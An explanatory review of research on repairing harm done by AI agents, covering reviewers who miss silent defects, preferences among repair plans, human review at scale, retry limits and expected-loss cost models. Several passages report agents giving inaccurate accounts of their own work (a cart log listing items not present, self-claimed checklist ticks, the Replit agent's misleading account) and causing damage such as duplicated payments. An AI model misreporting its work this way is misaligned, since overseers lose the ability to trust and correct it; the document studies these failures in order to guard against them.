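Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people on short Python tasks that a coding agent had carried out. Some of the agent's programs were correct, some visibly failed the supplied checks, and some had a silent defect, meaning they passed the checks but broke a requirement. Although the researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated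 their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did check, but often in the wrong place. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill and ignored them instead. Testing a cancelled charge would reveal nothing, while testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error at once. Across the 71 cases, the numbers fell at each stage:

- In 65, the participant did at least one check beyond the required one.
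- In 35, a check aimed at the task's particular risks produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30 of those, the participant understood the evidence.
- In 26 of those, the participant fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more in other ways.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went to the repair, so the gap doesn't measure how much longer a reviewer should look. Detection also varied widely by task, from 8% of defects in one to 75% in another.

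A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the latter result as suggestive because only six people contributed to it. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

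Silent defects also occur outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a login check written by the agent of Lovable, a company that makes an app-building tool. The check was reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked and kept out the rest. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A repair can also fail silently if it clears every alarm but leaves some of the damage in place.

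### What people want from a repair

Li and colleagues studied which repair plans people prefer, partly to train their plan-ranking model. They gave 230 people with programming skills written accounts of invented incidents, each with two possible plans. The raters scored both plans from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and chose the one they would want if the harm had happened to them. The study collected 1,150 comparisons.

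They then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of choosing a plan change when one score rises by a point and the others stay the same. Three qualities had a statistically clear effect:

| Quality | Coefficient | Change in the odds per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: how quickly someone could carry out the whole plan | +0.258 | 29% higher |
| Focus: dealing with the core problem without overreach | +0.249 | 28% higher |
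| Comprehensiveness: dealing with every harm and every part of the problem | −0.319 | 27% lower |

If people would choose a plan half the time, an extra point for speed raises that to about 56%, and an extra point for comprehensiveness lowers it to about 42%. The likelihood of success had almost no effect, which is hard to believe. Raters may have given similar scores for related qualities, which would make their effects hard to separate.

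Preferences also varied with the situation. Communication and respect for the user's choice mattered more in scenarios about mental health support or access rights, while speed mattered more in one group about routing city traffic.

Two people independently rated 150 of the pairs, and their agreement was low. Li and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The raters' kappa was 0.15. If raters choose each plan equally often, that corresponds to agreement on 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues conclude that there is often no single right repair, because people weigh the risks differently, but careless or confused raters would also lower the figure.

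A quick, narrow repair can be wrong even if most people prefer it. In an example from the same paper, an agent installs a malicious update that makes a computer join attacks on other machines. The quick response is to disconnect the network and end the malicious program. The thorough response is to wipe the disk, reinstall the operating system, change every password and check the other computers nearby. The quick response stops the attack sooner, but an attacker who has copied the passwords can still use them.

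One rater chose a plan that paused harmful content because the alternative "doesn't fix the problem right NOW". Another, judging a case with millions of dollars at stake, rejected a plan that stopped the harm but did nothing about the losses. An operator can often address both concerns by first containing the damage with a fast, reversible step and then looking for any remaining damage.

Narrow repairs are less likely to erase later legitimate work, and they make the most sense when the operator knows how far the damage extends. The raters read the plans but never saw the outcomes, so their choices can't show whether the quick plans would have worked. A model trained on those choices learns people's preferences, including any undue impatience.

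### Whether human repair can scale

Li and colleagues argue that relying on people to correct agents' harm is "neither scalable nor practical", especially as agents act with more autonomy. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and 5% go wrong. At ten minutes per failure, reviewing all 500 would take about 83 hours a day, or seven hours each for 12 people.

The usual answer is to reserve human review for failures that are rare, costly or irreversible. If software and agents handle 95% of 500 daily failures, 25 remain, and two people could review them in a day at half an hour each. Fewer interruptions might also reduce fatigue.

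Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the testers' poor results. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all the code he writes and often runs three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he approves its actions himself, because that work affects other teams.

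The reply depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the sorting rule labels a destructive command as routine, nobody reviews it, and Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels for tools show how easily a rule can understate severity. The reply also assumes that a person will perform better with a few serious cases than with hundreds of trivial prompts. That is plausible, but neither the Anthropic experiment nor the *Looks Fine to Me* study tested reviewers who get a case only once a week.

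### How handover fails

A person who takes over a repair may lack the records needed to do it. IT Brew quotes Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC, who recommends that agents leave critical changes to fixed scripts. A script can log who changed what and when, and save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it. Without such records, the person has to work out what was lost from whatever data survives, as PocketOS's founder did when he helped customers rebuild their bookings.

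Long traces are also hard to review. Eight of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do other work while the agent ran and come back later. Many then found the trace repetitive and hard to follow, and one said it was difficult to go back after missing a point.

The person may also have lost the skill the repair requires. Dissanayake and colleagues cite *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automating routine work takes away the practice people need when the automation fails. In the interviews that preceded the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, one programmer said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

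In the experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend across skill levels was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who delegate often are not necessarily better at catching agents' mistakes. Because the study compared people at one moment, it can't show whether delegation had eroded anyone's skill.

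Finally, the person may start with an account written by the agent that failed. The Replit user had to disregard such an account to get his data back, and smaller errors are easier to miss. In one food order in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

A polished summary can hide the same problem. In the third study, the ticks in the linked checklist were based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to reviewers' misplaced confidence.

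Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations away from its classifier for this reason. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own comments or the tools' replies. In Anthropic's tests, adding that text made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

People may need more context than a classifier does. Reviewers in the second study struggled when a summary separated the result from the steps that led to it. One compromise is to first show a person the evidence that a second agent would need, and then the failed agent's explanation. None of these studies tested that order.

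## Choosing a design by speed, cost and reliability

An operator can compare possible repairers by how fast they act, what they cost, how they tend to fail, and what they share with the agent that caused the damage. In the table, M marks entries based on measurement and R marks entries based on reasoning. The measurements cover different tasks, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

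| Repairer | Time to act | Running cost | Typical failure | Shared with the failed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Two or three steps for a typical recovery (M) | A few extra model calls (R) | Misses errors that produce no message (M) | Context, model and permissions (R) |
| Automatic restoration | Over 100 seconds after a crash, mostly spent detecting it (M) | Runs about 12% longer with a journal (M) | Repeats an outside action or erases later work (M) | Nothing, if the agent cannot reach the saved copies (R) |
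| Monitor | About 6 to 40 seconds for advice (M) | A model call for each check (R), partly offset by shorter runs (M) | False alarms, and advice the agent ignores (M) | The trace, sometimes the model, and the agent itself if it makes the repair (R) |
| Second agent | About 1 to 14 minutes for a cloud fault (M) | $0.16 to $0.88 for a cloud fault (M) | Makes the same mistake as the first agent (M) | Often the model, the context if it reads the full trace, and any permissions both hold (R) |
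| Person | Minutes for a small program (M), far longer if nobody is at work (R) | Labour, usually the largest cost (R) | Accepts faulty work that looks sound (M) | Often the agent's account of events (R) |

Outside checks also add operations and time when nothing goes wrong. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) counted operations in fault-free runs, including checks and readings of the system's state. The checks raised the count from two to five in a business task and from one to three in a map-publishing task. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that groups an agent's actions so that it can cancel them together. Across 45 risky workflows, approving every request added an average of 5.8 seconds, or 22.7% of the task time.

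Some published recovery times are assumptions. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) reports a median of 12.2 seconds for recovery with human approval and 4.5 seconds for retrying a tool, but it simulated the delays, so the 12.2-second figure doesn't show how fast people respond.

### The expected-loss rule

The choice depends on how much damage a failed repair would leave. Call that damage H, in dollars. Then

expected loss = cost of repair + cost of delay + P(repair fails) × H

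Suppose, for illustration, that self-repair costs $0.15 and fails 40% of the time, while a person's repair costs $43 and fails 5% of the time. Both costs include delay. If a failed repair costs H dollars, the expected loss is 0.15 + 0.40H for self-repair and 43 + 0.05H for a person's repair.

In a staged design, the agent tries first and a $0.50 check decides whether a person should take over. Suppose the check sends 80% of bad repairs and 10% of good ones to a person. The expected loss follows in four steps:

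1. Every case costs $0.15 for the attempt and $0.50 for the check, or $0.65.
2. The person receives 80% of the 40% of repairs that are bad, which is 32% of all cases, and 10% of the 60% that are good, which is 6%. Together that makes 38%, at an average cost of 0.38 × $43 = $16.34 per case. The running cost is therefore $16.99.
3. The check misses 20% of the bad repairs, or 8% of all cases. The person fails on 5% of the 32%, or another 1.6%. The design therefore fails in 9.6% of cases, assuming that the person leaves good repairs alone.
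4. The expected loss is 16.99 + 0.096H.

| Damage if the repair fails | Self-repair | Staged design | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **$4.15** | $17.95 | $43.50 |
| $200 | $80.15 | **$36.19** | $53.00 |
| $2,000 | $800.15 | $208.99 | **$143.00** |

Self-repair is cheapest when H is below about $55, the staged design when H is between about $55 and $565, and the person when H is above about $565. Self-repair and the staged design cost the same when 0.304H = 16.84, and the staged design and the person cost the same when 0.046H = 26.01.

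DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler version of the rule for an agent that must either act on its own judgement or ask a person. If the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error, and asking costs the person's labour. The agent should therefore ask when

p < 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost)

If a person's labour costs $43 and an error costs $430, the agent should act only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. This rule assumes that the person is always right.

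The agent's own estimate of p is a poor guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked for help. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, and some were more cautious than others. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini asked for help half the time if that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini the cost of errors and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions about when to ask from 64.7% to 87.1%. An operator would still do better to measure the failure rate than to rely on the agent's estimate.

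Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, combine reliability and cost in a single score:

efficiency = recovery rate ÷ (1 + 0.5 × cost)

Cost is measured in tokens and scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 is the run that used the most tokens. A method that recovers 90% of the time at a cost of 1 scores 0.6, the same as one that recovers 60% of the time at a cost of 0. Accepting fewer recoveries to save tokens may be reasonable for a mistyped search, but not for a customer database. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases because it leaves out H.

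### How the answer changes

The staged design is sensitive to its assumptions. Each row of this table changes one of them:

| Change to the example | Expected loss of the staged design | Where the staged design is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.99 + 0.096H | $55 to $565 |
| Failed self-repairs destroy evidence or backups, so the person then fails 50% of the time | 16.99 + 0.24H | $105 to $137 |
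| The checker shares the agent's errors and catches 40% of bad repairs | 10.11 + 0.248H | $66 to $166 |
| Waiting for a person costs another $200 | 92.99 + 0.096H | $305 to about $3,260 |

The staged design is never the cheapest if failed self-repairs do so much damage that the person then fails more than about 57% of the time. Saving a copy of the damaged system before the agent touches it prevents much of this harm.

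When a checker shares the agent's errors, fewer cases reach a person, so the running cost falls from $16.99 to $10.11 while the failure rate rises from 9.6% to 24.8%. An operator who watched only the cost would think the design had improved.

When delay is expensive, repair by the agent is the better choice over a much wider range of damage. But delay can also increase H, for example while a malicious program copies customer records. In such cases, containment has to come first.

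The person's 5% failure rate may be too low. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, people left 61% of silent defects in place. If the person fails more than about 12% of the time, the staged design beats sending every case to the person, however large H is, because most of the agent's good repairs never reach the person. This assumes that the person does equally well on the cases the agent got wrong, which are probably harder.

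### Measured costs of staged designs

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured a staged design in which a strong model takes over from a cheap one. The study used 500 real software issues, with tests to judge the results, and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table covers only issues that the cheap model was still working on at the switch.

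| Design | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Strong model continues with the changed files and full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Strong model continues with the changed files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Strong model restarts from the original files | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

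Ganz and colleagues calculated the last row by adding the cost of the abandoned work to the strong model's results. For the Claude pair, discarding the cheap model's work and restarting cost less than continuing with the full history and solved more issues. Continuing with only the changed files was slightly cheaper than restarting but solved fewer issues. For the GPT pair, continuing with the full history was cheaper than restarting but solved far fewer issues. These results support restoring the original state before handing over, where possible. An operator can reset a folder of code, but not a live database that customers have kept using.

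The history did help when a cheap model took over from a strong one. Removing it lowered the share of issues solved from 65.6% to 60.9% for Claude and from 81.0% to 75.4% for GPT. A record of good work seems to help the next model more than a record of poor work, which may partly explain why KC and Budathoki's agents benefited from the trace.

The expected-loss rule also shows when to skip the cheap model. Opus 4.7 cost $0.32 more per issue than Haiku 4.5 and failed 18.5 percentage points less often, so it was the better choice if an unsolved issue cost more than about $1.73. For the GPT pair, the threshold is about $1.64. The staged designs switched models at set points in the run, so a design that switches when a good check finds a problem might do better.

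Human costs are harder to find. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, includes a formula for a staged design in which an expert reviews a model's draft and redoes the task if the draft is unsatisfactory. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) re-examines its figures. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. The expected time is

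4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. *GDPval* also assumes that the review is perfect. These tasks were not repairs, but they show how quickly review can use up the savings. In the illustrative example, a $0.50 check examines every repair. If a person did that check for 27% of the cost of a full repair, as in *GDPval*, the running cost would rise from $16.99 to about $28.

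### How many attempts to allow

Whether an agent should keep trying depends on the damage an attempt might do as well as its running cost. A $0.15 attempt that might avoid a $43 repair is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 0.35% of the time, so if running cost were the only concern, the agent should keep trying almost indefinitely. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of causing another $100 of damage, it has to succeed at least 5% of the time to be worthwhile.

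Each retry also gives the check another chance to accept a bad repair. The next table assumes that the agent tries again whenever the check rejects its repair, and that the check misses 20% of bad repairs at random. In the middle column, each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success. In the last column, a persistent fault makes every attempt fail in 40% of cases, and every attempt succeeds in the rest.

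| Attempts allowed | Bad repairs accepted, errors by chance | Bad repairs accepted, persistent fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 26.9% |

With a persistent fault and no limit on attempts, every bad repair eventually passes, and the check might as well not exist.

Experiments with coding models also support a low limit on repair attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models on short programming problems, returning the error message after each failure. Two rounds of repair produced 76% to 95% of the improvement that four rounds did. On one set of problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 63.8% solved to 86.8% after one repair, 91.8% after two and 93.8% after four. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of logical mistakes. They could stop once their code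 passed reliable tests, which an agent repairing a live system may lack.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with an exponential curve:

effectiveness at attempt t = initial effectiveness × e^(−λt)

A larger λ means a faster decline, and effectiveness halves every ln(2) ÷ λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so effectiveness halved about every 1.5 attempts. Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn recommend clearing the conversation at that point and starting again from the original problem. Part of the decline may occur because models solve the easy problems first, and a fresh start does not make the remaining ones easier. Most of the models tested are also old.

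Matching the remedy to the failure can help as much as allowing an extra retry. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) planted faults in 100 tasks with simulated tools. Their program chose a remedy by type of failure, such as fetching fresh data when the data was stale. It completed 94.0% of tasks with one recovery attempt, while plain retrying completed 85.3% with one attempt and 93.8% with two. In a separate test where tools returned wrong but plausible answers, designs without a verifier passed on an undetected error in 13% to 18% of cases. Allowing more retries can't help with errors that go undetected.

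A limit also has to cover every layer of software that can retry. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a program in which one layer runs six rounds and another tries the request three times in each round, so a single failure can lead to 18 requests. It recommends a fixed limit on the total time and number of attempts for each failure.

### An order of decisions

These considerations suggest an order for handling an error:

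1. Stop the agent if the effect may be irreversible, or if nobody knows whether the action took effect.
2. If the error is reversible, save the current state and let the agent make a small, fixed number of attempts.
3. Test the result with evidence from outside the agent's context.
4. If the test fails or the attempts run out, restore the saved state where possible and pass the case to a second agent or a person, depending on H.

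Stopping matters most when a reply goes missing, because the obvious response is to resend the request. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with faults in operations that change data. Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled the fault in 11.8% of these runs and Claude Opus 5 in 27.3%. About a third of those mistakes duplicated an effect, such as a payment, so duplicates occurred in roughly 4% and 10% of all runs with faults, respectively.

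Software that retries by rule can also repeat an action that can't be undone. In a test by *Atomix* (2026), a system that returned to a checkpoint and replayed its steps sent an irreversible confirmation twice. Only 25% of its runs ended cleanly, compared with 65% for a design that managed the effects as transactions. *Permission to Retry* (2026) compared retry policies on 42 test histories. A policy that checked a ledger of past effects before retrying passed all 42, partly because it reported six outcomes as unknown. The simplest policy passed 30. It reported 27 successes, but the test could confirm only 15 completed actions.

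Published recovery policies all limit the number of attempts but differ in which action comes first. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) requires a program to retry, then patch the failed step, then make a new plan, without skipping any of these stages. This order keeps the response as small as possible and suits a temporary fault. But the required retry is useless after a permission is refused and risky after a payment times out.

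Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, instead starts by classifying the failure. The program retries after temporary faults, with increasing, randomised delays, but never after invalid inputs or denied permissions. It limits retries both within each run and across all runs, and when they run out, it passes the case to a fallback or a person. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robots, also matches the response to the type of failure. If the robot can't find an object, it looks again and then changes its view, but after an unsafe action it stops and hands over to a person. The program can also block a failed action from being repeated unless there is new evidence.

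Classifying first is better for an agent that can do lasting damage, provided the classification is right. An operator who is unsure whether an effect is reversible should treat it as irreversible until someone has checked.

The policies are more specific about failing services than about damaged data. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example thresholds for cutting off a service, such as errors in half of all calls within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row. A test call every 30 seconds then checks whether the service has recovered. An agent that deletes the wrong volume with one successful command would trigger neither threshold. The same guidance recommends quarterly exercises in which engineers deliberately cause failures outside the production system. An operator could include damaged data in those exercises and use the results to replace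 the 40%, 80% and 5% in the illustrative example with measured rates.
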